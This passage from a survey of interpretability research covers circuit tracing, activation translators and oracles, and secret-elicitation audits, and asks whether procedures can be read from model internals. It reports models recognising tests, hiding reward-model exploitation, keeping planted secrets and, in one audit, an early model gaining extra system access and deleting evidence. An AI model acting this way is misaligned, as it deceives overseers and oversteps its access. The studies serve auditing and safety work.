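Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those, they describe only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic estimates that each circuit takes a few hours of human effort, for prompts of only tens of words. If a few hours means three, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, one good explanation takes about twelve hours.

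Much of that time goes into making the graph readable by interpreting the features, grouping related ones by hand and deciding which paths matter. Where the replacement network fails to match Claude, the graph has "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point. On a multiple-choice question, a graph could therefore show that Claude copied the letter next to the right option without showing how it identified that option.

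A bigger problem for anyone hoping to extract a recipe is that each graph explains only one output token. A recipe of 200 tokens would need 200 graphs, or about 600 hours of work at three hours each. The graphs would mainly explain why Claude wrote those words, and the order of the steps, the amounts and the warnings are already in the text. A circuit is more likely to add information when the model does a lot of computation to produce a single token, as it does in mental arithmetic.

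Tracing has become easier to try since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws the graphs automatically for popular open-weight models, and a website for exploring the graphs. A person still has to interpret them.

### Turning a network into a program

Software can also write out the procedure. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, a system that converts small recurrent networks into Python code. Recurrent networks read their input one item at a time and update a hidden state after each item.

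Suppose a network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether it has seen an odd number of ones so far. After training, its hidden states should fall into two clusters, one for odd and one for even. MIPS labels these clusters with whole numbers, say 0 for even and 1 for odd, and records how each input changes the label. A zero leaves the label unchanged, and a one flips it. MIPS then searches for a short formula that fits this table. Here the formula is "new state = old state XOR input", where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. It translates directly into a line of Python.

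MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, and GPT-4, which wrote programs in the ordinary way, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 failed, so together they solved 43. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that people can get a procedure from a model's internals when its answers don't supply it. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current models are far better programmers, so they may be able to solve those 13 tasks if prompted well.

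The comparison also involves two different models. GPT-4 had no access to what the small networks had learned, and the small networks couldn't answer questions about their methods. MIPS needs no human-written code or algorithms to learn from, so it could in principle extract a method that nobody has described, and better language models won't remove that advantage. But this works only if the network's hidden states fall into a manageable number of clusters, which seems much less likely for a large language model than for a network that counts ones.

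### Rediscovering nuclear physics

*From Neurons to Neutrons* tries something closer to Olah's microscope. Kitouni and colleagues trained networks on 3,363 atomic nuclei and then looked inside for physics. The inputs were the number of protons, Z, and the number of neutrons, N. The main quantity to predict was the binding energy, which is the energy needed to break a nucleus into separate particles. Physicists have had a good approximate formula for it since 1935. With A = N + Z, the formula is

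E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z)

The first term grows with the size of the nucleus. The next three correct for particles at the surface, repulsion between protons, and an imbalance between the numbers of protons and neutrons. The last term raises the energy if Z and N are both even and lowers it if both are odd.

The researchers plotted the networks' representations of each number of protons or neutrons along the few directions in which the representations varied most. The numbers formed a spiral. Stretching the spiral by 20% shifted the predictions by a roughly constant amount per particle, much as changing the first term would. Deeper in the network, one component closely resembled the even-odd term. Another had a staircase pattern that appears in the shell model but not in the formula. The shell model is a later theory that explains why nuclei with certain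 "magic" numbers of particles are especially stable.

The networks had learned all this from data alone, but the researchers identified the components by calculating terms that physicists already knew and looking for the closest matches. Like using a probe to pick the right answer from a list, this method works only for terms that someone has already thought of.

The spiral also partly reflects the training method. A network trained without a penalty on large weights did about as well on test data but had no spiral, so it would be a mistake to treat the spiral as a fact about nuclei.

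They also tried to extract a new formula. A program searched for short expressions that matched the network's two most useful components, and combining them gave

E = −88,063 (−0.09 + 10⁻⁶Z²) [A + 2.5 sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] − 171,332 × 0.97^N + 95,815

in thousands of electronvolts (keV). For the common form of iron, with 26 protons and 30 neutrons, it gives about 487,000 keV. The measured value is about 492,000. The formula's typical error was around 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 for the 1935 formula on the same data. Searching for a formula in the data directly, without the network, gave considerably worse results.

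Anyone with a calculator can use this formula, but Kitouni and colleagues concede that it is harder to interpret than the 1935 formula. Each term of the older formula has a physical reason behind it, but the sine in the new one has no obvious explanation. Physicists would most need one to trust the results for exotic nuclei that no laboratory can make. The researchers claim in their conclusion to have a full description of the networks' algorithm, but they write in an appendix that the picture is not yet completely clear. They also stress that people who know nuclear physics had to do the decoding.

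### World models and policies

These cases bear on a claim about which parts of a network people could ever understand. The claim comes from an online forum comment on the open agency architecture, a proposal for making AI safe by checking its plans against an explicit model of the world. The comment argues that people could keep the part they understand of a learned world model, which predicts what will happen, throw away the rest and still have something good enough to use. It argues that this probably won't work for policies, which choose what to do, and gives the example of Go, where the rules fit on a page but the best way to play is far beyond human understanding.

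The nuclear case supports the claim about world models, since people did get a usable formula by discarding most of the network. However, the formula is off by thousands of keV, while the networks matched their training data to within tens. Networks usually do worse on new data than on their training data, but someone who only wanted accurate energies for ordinary nuclei would probably still do better to run the network than to use the formula.

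Some policies are simple enough for a person to learn in an afternoon. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. The best policy is to write the pile sizes in binary and always leave an even number of ones in every column. Parts of a complicated policy can be readable too. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, and when they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". They found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined. World models, however, can be too complicated to understand. Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that for some problems an interpretable model may not exist.

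A better way to divide these cases is by the length of the shortest description that still works. Nim and modular addition have short descriptions. The best play in Go has no short description, as far as anyone knows. Neither does the bag of heuristics that Llama uses for subtraction, even though subtraction itself has an easy rule.

The forum comment is right that simplifying a world model tends to do less damage than simplifying a policy. A rough formula for binding energy is slightly wrong nearly everywhere, while a Go player who follows a simplified strategy may lose the whole game through one bad move. But a world model is further from a procedure. A potter with a formula that predicts how a glaze will turn out still has to search for a firing schedule that gives the right result, whereas a policy would supply the schedule. The comment also suggests that software could prove certain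 properties of a policy without anyone understanding it, which might make the policy safer to use but wouldn't teach the potter anything.

### What makes a procedure recoverable

The modular-addition network was close to an ideal case. Five frequencies and a few identities replace a table of 12,769 answers, and a computer can check them all in moments. The network learned no other task that could complicate the analysis. Few useful computations inside a language model are likely to be so short, isolated and easy to test exhaustively.

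The researchers also relied heavily on what they already knew. Nanda and colleagues knew trigonometric identities, and the structure of modular multiplication became clear only after someone applied a less familiar piece of mathematics. The nuclear physicists could compare what they found with ninety years of theory. In each case, they already had a good idea of what the procedure might look like, so they used the internals more to choose among possibilities than to learn a procedure from scratch. Someone without that background would have seen a spiral or a spread of frequencies but probably not worked out the procedure.

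A traced circuit is therefore most likely to be more useful than a model's answers when the model does a task well, the task follows a short rule, and nobody has yet explained that rule in writing. None of these studies demonstrates all three. Addition has a short rule, but textbooks already explain it. The nuclear networks may well contain corrections that physicists haven't written down, but Kitouni and colleagues were still trying to decode them when they published.

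## Translating activations into sentences

Someone still has to interpret a list of features or a graph of a circuit. Two newer tools use a second language model for this, which takes an activation as input and writes about it in ordinary sentences that anyone can read. But language models are good at writing plausible sentences about things that aren't there, so the reader needs a way to tell whether a sentence came from the activation.

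### Learning to translate without an answer key

Nobody has a collection of activations paired with correct descriptions, so a translator can't learn from worked examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got around this problem with two copies of the model they wanted to read. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error

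L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The verbalizer earns a higher reward when its description leads to a closer match, and the reconstructor learns from the same attempts. The two together form a natural language autoencoder. Its score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (the error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70.

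Untrained copies write nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce those descriptions from the matching activations, which means it starts out imitating one model's guesses about another's thoughts. This stage gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the reconstruction training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

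The reward does not depend on whether a description is true or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions or translated them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

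### What the descriptions revealed

Developers test models in staged situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions indicated Claude recognised a test 16% of the time in an evaluation of destructive coding, although it never mentioned this in its text. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on the company's website.

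These percentages depend on an arbitrary rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one description mentioned a test, so sampling more tokens would have raised the figures. They recommend using the measure only for comparisons. In a scenario that tempts Claude to commit blackmail, the descriptions even missed some of the suspicion Claude had written in its reply, because few of the sampled tokens came from that part.

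The measure did move as expected when the researchers pushed the model's hidden states towards or away from awareness of a test, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. That is a weaker claim than saying Claude had the thought given in one of the blackmail descriptions, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

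The figures compare the descriptions with what Claude volunteered, not with what it would have answered if asked, so they don't show that the knowledge was hidden either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a follow-up question about whether the transcript came from an evaluation might also work. They prefer the descriptions because a question invites the model to reconsider the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model might lie. Those are good reasons for an auditor, but the figures still don't include the best answer that questioning could elicit.

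A stronger case for reading activations comes from a fault that nobody knew how to ask the model about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the first Russian word of the reply, and before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers began to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples. The descriptions were actionable in Orgad and colleagues' sense, because the developers learned from them which data to look for.

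The most demanding test was an auditing game, in which an AI agent had to find the common cause of a model's odd behaviour. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The documents described 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the Haiku model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that the agent found the cause between 12% and 15% of the time with the autoencoder but no access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

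Even with the better tool, at least 85% of the audits failed. An agent that could search the documents from the first stage of training often found the invented study almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing. The result also depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained just before the model's midpoint produced terms for reward-model bias. One trained two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits, so an auditor who read only that layer would have learned about the chocolate but not the reason for it.

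### Putting questions to an activation

The verbalizer's description may not cover what the reader wants to know. An activation oracle, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, takes a question along with the activations. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they might instruct a model to act like a pirate, record its activations and train the oracle to answer questions about how the model will behave. They also train it to tell whether a text is positive in tone, or which words came just before or after the activation.

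The researchers tested the oracles in four audits of models that had learned secrets or bad behaviour through fine-tuning. One model gave clues to a secret word but would not state it, so the researchers asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method in three of the four audits, although they were trained only on activations from the models before fine-tuning. An oracle that names the word has produced a value on the five-grade scale, because nobody gave it a list of candidates.

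An oracle can also guess the answer from the question, so a verbalizer mentioning Russian unprompted is better evidence than an oracle answering "yes" when asked whether the user is Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on electronic locks, gave an explanation about memorable brand names.

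An oracle can also draw a conclusion that the target model's activations don't contain. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations represent several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained on questions about nationality might combine the clues itself. That may not matter to a reader who only wants to know where the user comes from, but the answer would be the oracle's inference and not something read from the model.

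*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports several failures. Just before a model answered A or B, the oracle predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.55, little better than guessing. When asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle made up numbers. It did better at predicting the next and previous tokens in a model's reasoning, scoring 0.38 and 0.45 out of 1, while a language model that saw the same tokens as text scored 0.30 and 0.20.

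The most instructive failure involved Chinese models that give false answers on politically censored subjects. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of one of these models, Qwen, so it already had the censored facts. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that it answered more readily when it received no activations. Training it as an oracle seems to have partly undone the censorship, and a fact obtained that way doesn't count as hidden knowledge read from the activations. The same doubt would apply if someone turned a copy of a model into an oracle and got an answer on a dangerous subject that the original refuses to discuss, because the retraining might just have removed the refusal.

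### Telling a decoded fact from an invented one

A reader can check some of a description's claims against the text the model was reading. One description, produced while Claude was completing a couplet about a rabbit, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another named a particular Korean chronicle that the passage did not mention, although the passage was about Korean historical records.

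Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such errors and found some rough signs of which claims are true. Claims about the theme of a passage are more often true than claims about names or quotations. A claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once. Deleting a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though this test is too noisy to judge any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

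Reconstruction only weakly encourages accuracy because a description can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. For example, a description might read "firing a copper glaze at 1,240 degrees" when the passage gave 1,180. It would still pick out the right activation if the other 999 had nothing to do with kilns, but it would get the temperature wrong, which is the detail a potter who already knows the subject would need.

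Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to remove the errors through training. For a short period at the end of training, they used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge could compare claims only with the text and its likely continuations, and they instructed it to ignore claims about the model's inner state. So this training improves the claims a reader could already check, and may or may not improve the others.

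Testing a claim about the inner state requires an experiment. In one test, a system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that it would earn a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of its activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two activations to Claude's hidden state. This made Claude give odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did, which suggests that the description captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of Claude. A similar edit to change the rhyme in the couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

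A good account of a model's reasons should also help someone predict how the model will behave. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests this by checking whether an account helps sort true from false claims that a specific edit to a prompt will change how often a model does something. For example, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether a model misstated the function's range. Bazzani and Mossing report that several tools based on activations, including natural language autoencoders, gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes scoring utility, invention and writing quality separately, which would at least keep fluency from being counted as accuracy.

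A reader who wants facts about the world has a further problem, because the translator is itself a language model and may supply facts from its own training. One control is to run it with no activation, or with one from a model that lacks the fact, and see whether the same sentence appears. If it does, the activation contributed nothing. Otherwise, the reader still has to check whether the fact is true, since a model can store mistakes and a translator can translate them accurately.

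### Auditors with and without the internals

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) made the most direct comparison between reading a model's internals and asking the model directly. The researchers fine-tuned three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The first gave clues to a secret word, such as "gold". The second obeyed an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to answer in the style of a telegram, without revealing the instruction. The third wrote replies suited to a woman or to a man, as if it knew the user's gender. Because the researchers had planted the secrets, they could check every guess about them.

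A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It saw one exchange, either an ordinary conversation or one in which the user demanded the secret. Sometimes it also saw a readout from the audited model's internals, either a list of words related to the hidden state or features from a sparse autoencoder. For the direct demands, the researchers also tested ways of getting the secret through text alone. The table gives the best result of each kind, out of 100. For the instruction, the score measures how close the best of five guesses came to its meaning. For gender, chance is 50.

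| Secret and conversation | Exchange only | With the best internal readout | With the best text-only technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, ordinary | 42 | 85 | not tested |
| Instruction, ordinary | 24 | 49 | not tested |
| Gender, ordinary | 52 | 85 | not tested |
| Word, direct demand | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Instruction, direct demand | 13 | 52 | 97 |
| Gender, direct demand | 50 | 87 | 98 |

Readouts from the internals helped in every row. Similar readouts from the original models, which had no secrets, generally didn't help and often misled the auditor, so the useful information came from the fine-tuned models. But wherever the researchers tried both, the best text-only technique did better than the best readout, and it recovered nearly everything for the instruction and the user's gender.

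The auditors were also deliberately weak. A person told that the secret word is linked to wedding rings and Olympic victory would probably guess it without any readout. For the encoded instruction, the researchers chose an auditor that could not decode it, because a more capable one could have read it from the prompt. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might also have uncovered the secrets.

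Reading almost always failed to recover the word when the prompt demanded it directly, which shows a limit of reading in general. A model can refuse without retrieving the word, and its hidden states then contain little trace of it. A readout covers what the model is computing at that moment, not everything stored in its weights. Someone who wants to read a fact must first find a prompt that makes the model use it, and that is already much of the work of asking well.

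The best readout also varied with the secret. Feature descriptions were best for gender, while word lists were best for the other two secrets. One kind of word list lowered the auditor's score on the encoded instruction in ordinary conversation from 24 to 19. The researchers could see which readout to trust because they had the answers, which a real auditor would not have.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) later used translators on models of the first kind. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, they subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping model and translated the difference. The translations revealed the secret word for most of the models, but the method requires a copy of the model from before it learned the secret.

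In all these tests, the secret is a single planted fact: a word, a short instruction or one of two genders. A model learns a chemical synthesis or a surgical technique from many documents over a long period of training, and may store it quite differently from a planted fact. Recovering one word is also a much smaller task than recovering twenty steps in the right order.

Bazzani and Mossing tested something closer to natural knowledge, because they didn't plant any in the model. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, blog posts, old books and student essays, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the student's native language. Then they gave it only the translated activations from a few places in each text. For nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from the translations than from the text itself. Its activations evidently held clues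 that it didn't use when answering from the text.

However, Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better than either when it read the text. For these questions, a person would learn more by asking a stronger model than by translating the activations of a weaker one. The experiment varied only the wording of the question, and fine-tuning Qwen on labelled examples might close much of the gap, as it did in the tests by Yuchi and colleagues.

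### What a model can put into words

If a model can already report most of what it represents, a translator has little to add. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers a way to estimate how much it can report. The researchers measured how a small change to the hidden state at one layer affects the final hidden states, at that token and all later ones. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, and read a hidden state h with

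lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

This is the model's last step with J added. It ranks the words that the hidden state tends to make the model write, now or later, across many contexts. The researchers treat part of a hidden state as reportable if it can be described using a few of these words. That part accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

To test whether this part is what the model reports, the researchers recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states for a range of concepts and split each one in two. The reportable part held about 6% or 7% of the variance. They then asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and replaced one part of the chosen concept with the same part of another concept. Swapping the reportable part put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, at equal strength, did so in 5% of trials, and this smaller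 effect vanished when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the reportable part.

Some of the other 90% or more becomes reportable when a question calls for it, so asking Claude is enough to learn it. In one experiment, Claude read a passage that called for an adjective next and supplied one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the readout. When the researchers asked beforehand which part of speech would come next, the word appeared in the readout as Claude read the same passage, and Claude answered correctly.

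Other content may never become reportable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to state the trigger, even where other interpretability tools can detect it. They are unsure whether their own method would find it, because the verbalizer is also a language model and may be unable to state the trigger either.

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 does not prove that the descriptions put much of this other content into words, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model's early layers and can supply content from its own weights. The rebuilt activation is the reconstructor's hidden state after reading the description. If the description mentions that a passage is in Spanish, the reconstructor can add the patterns for Spanish grammar itself. The activation is then rebuilt well, but a person reading the description learns only which language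 the passage is in. The kind of knowledge that Olah hoped to read with a microscope can therefore pass from one copy of a model to another without appearing in the description.

### Expertise and procedures

With these tools, experts don't have to study examples to name a feature or group the nodes of a graph. Anthropic says using an oracle is almost as simple as using a chatbot. The user only has to choose which activations to give the oracle.

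Choosing which tokens and layers to translate takes some knowledge, though, and a beginner who picked one token from one layer could easily miss what was there. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the secret word appeared mostly at the very start of the model's reply. For six of the secret-keeping models, the translator found the word more reliably in earlier layers than in the one it was trained on. Averaging the activations over a longer stretch of text made the secret word harder to find, but it made invented results easier to detect, as long as the stretch didn't run past the invention.

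Checking the descriptions takes more skill than reading them. In one audit, a rigged calculator gave Claude the answer 492, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. To confirm this, the researchers traced a circuit, which is the kind of work that translation was supposed to replace. A person without the skill to do this has to trust the descriptions they can't verify.

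The volume of text is also a practical problem. Each activation produces about 500 tokens of description, so translating every token of a 200-token answer would produce 100,000 tokens from a single layer. An AI agent could read that much, though the one in the auditing game usually failed. Trained translators for several open models are free to download, so people studying those models don't need to train their own. The reconstruction training for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

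None of these studies obtained a multi-step procedure that the model could not state. The closest attempts use mathematics problems that a model must answer immediately, so any working has to happen internally. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026), Hu and Greenblatt tested whether translators can recover that working and concluded that the publicly available ones possibly can, "but definitely not reliably". Bazzani and Mossing looked only for a mention of a plausible technique, such as "using Vieta's formula". A translator that had inferred the problem and the answer could supply a plausible technique by itself, and naming a technique is much less than giving the steps. Scores on their test also fell as training continued, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

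A translator works on one activation at a time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it can't show which algorithm a model uses or how its representations combine across layers. It can add a motive to steps that are already visible. Bazzani and Mossing describe an audit in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to give itself more access to a computer system and then deleted the evidence. Those steps were visible in what the model had written and done, and the translator's descriptions portrayed the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection.

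## Experts who learned from a model's internals

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether studying a model's internals can improve a person's skills, using four chess grandmasters. Most tests of translated activations don't show this, because they used an AI system as the reader and asked it to recover a planted secret. The journal PNAS published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

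The model was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It plays far better than any person but can't explain its moves. It can give a player only a move, an evaluation or an expected line of play.

An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022), used probes to find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's hidden states. These probes can't find concepts that players don't already have. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that chess networks have concepts unknown to players. In another network that plays at grandmaster level, the researchers could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers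 might contain concepts that players have no words for, which would fit Olah's guess that a model's concepts become alien somewhere past human level. They might also contain familiar concepts in a form that is harder to read.

### Finding a concept without naming it

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search that tries out possible continuations. From any position, the search produces one preferred line of play and many lines that it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction in the network's hidden states that separates the preferred line from the rejected ones. For each candidate concept, they solved for a list of weights v:

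minimise Σ |v| such that v · h⁺ ≥ v · h⁻ after every move

Here h⁺ is the hidden state at some point in the preferred line, and h⁻ is the one at the same point in a rejected line. The inequality is reversed for plans that prevent something. Minimising the sum of absolute values favours a list that is mostly zeros, so that the concept includes as little irrelevant information as possible. A list of all zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version must also require some minimum difference.

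Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers and the minimum difference is 1. The preferred line's state minus the rejected line's is (2, 1, 0) after the first move and (2, −1, 1) after the second. The best solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a difference of 1 both times. Its second and third entries are zero because the first number is enough to tell the lines apart.

A real hidden state in one of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 numbers, so a few moves leave a great many solutions possible. To narrow these down, they added comparisons with rejected lines that branch off later in the plan. They also started only from positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker one. These positions tend to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training.

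Many of the resulting directions applied to a single position or matched something that players already knew, so the researchers used two filters to remove them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each direction, they collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose an earlier version that initially picked the finished version's move in less than 20% of the positions. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

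The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions from each set of hidden states. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could rebuild it more accurately than an equal number of directions from human games, no matter how many were used. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, only 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

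A concept that passes the second filter is poorly represented in grandmasters' games, but the players may still know about it. They might avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

### Four grandmasters

All four players held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, in three phases. In the first, the player tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. In the second, the player studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In the third, the player tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, or told the players which puzzles shared a concept. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, apparently counting the repeats in the second phase.

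| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

(The preprint gives the last score as 44%, or 7 out of 16.) Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, scored the same on three and got worse on two.

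One concept seems to combine small improvements in piece placement with an unusual long-term sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then brought the bishop back to e3. The advanced pawn weakens the black king, and White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

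The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with gains on eight concepts, losses on two and no change on three, it can't be below about 0.3. Even at 0.3, the average gain would be unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is a good deal weaker than it would be at 0.12.

The more serious problem is the lack of a control group. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, so they didn't deliberately make the later ones easier. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one easy puzzle can raise a score by 25 percentage points. The players may also have learned what kind of answer to expect, since seeing a dozen solutions full of quiet, counterintuitive moves might lead anyone to look for more. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already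 look for such moves and are therefore less susceptible.

The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, because a puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The study didn't check whether the grandmasters played better chess afterward. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

### What the vectors contributed

The model's internals helped the researchers decide which positions to show the grandmasters. The grandmasters saw positions, moves and calculations, but no hidden states or vectors. Chess programs routinely give their users the same kinds of information, and players were learning from such programs long before this study, usually by asking about positions that interested them.

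Comparing players who studied the selected puzzles with players who studied other positions from AlphaZero's games would show whether that choice mattered. The researchers made this comparison with networks. A student network trained on positions from one concept learned to match the fully trained AlphaZero's moves much faster than one trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

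The student trained on one concept also did better on random positions than the student trained on random positions. This suggests that the method finds generally instructive positions, and perhaps that the shared concept matters less than it appears. A second control would also be useful in studies with people, using positions where two versions of AlphaZero play different moves. Those positions can be found from the moves alone, and a grandmaster might learn just as much from them.

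If the vectors helped, they did so without giving anyone a description. Schut and colleagues wrote their own account of the bishop concept and warn that it may not fully capture the idea. They also drew a graph connecting the concept to ones that players already know, including "space" (control of more of the board) and recapturing pieces, but these links only hint at what the concept is. On the five-grade scale, the grandmasters may have gained some skill without receiving a procedure. What they learned looks like tacit knowledge, since they could apply it to new positions although nobody had put it into words.

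### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, and Prima Mente, which develops AI models for neuroscience, describe a medical finding that can be stated in one sentence. Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. A classifier built on the model's hidden states could detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in a blood sample.

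Pleiades doesn't work in ordinary language, so nobody could ask it how it recognised Alzheimer's. The researchers expected it to rely on methylation, because earlier studies had linked methylation changes to the disease. Probes showed that the hidden states accurately encoded both the methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states into features, and estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

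They used this clue to build a much simpler classifier. They took seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate variables. They resampled the training data 100 times and kept the 11 variables that proved useful at least 90 times. They combined these 11 in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

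The researchers tested the result on 25 people from a separate study. For comparison, they applied the same process to methylation and to the cell types the fragments came from.

| Variables used | AUROC in the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
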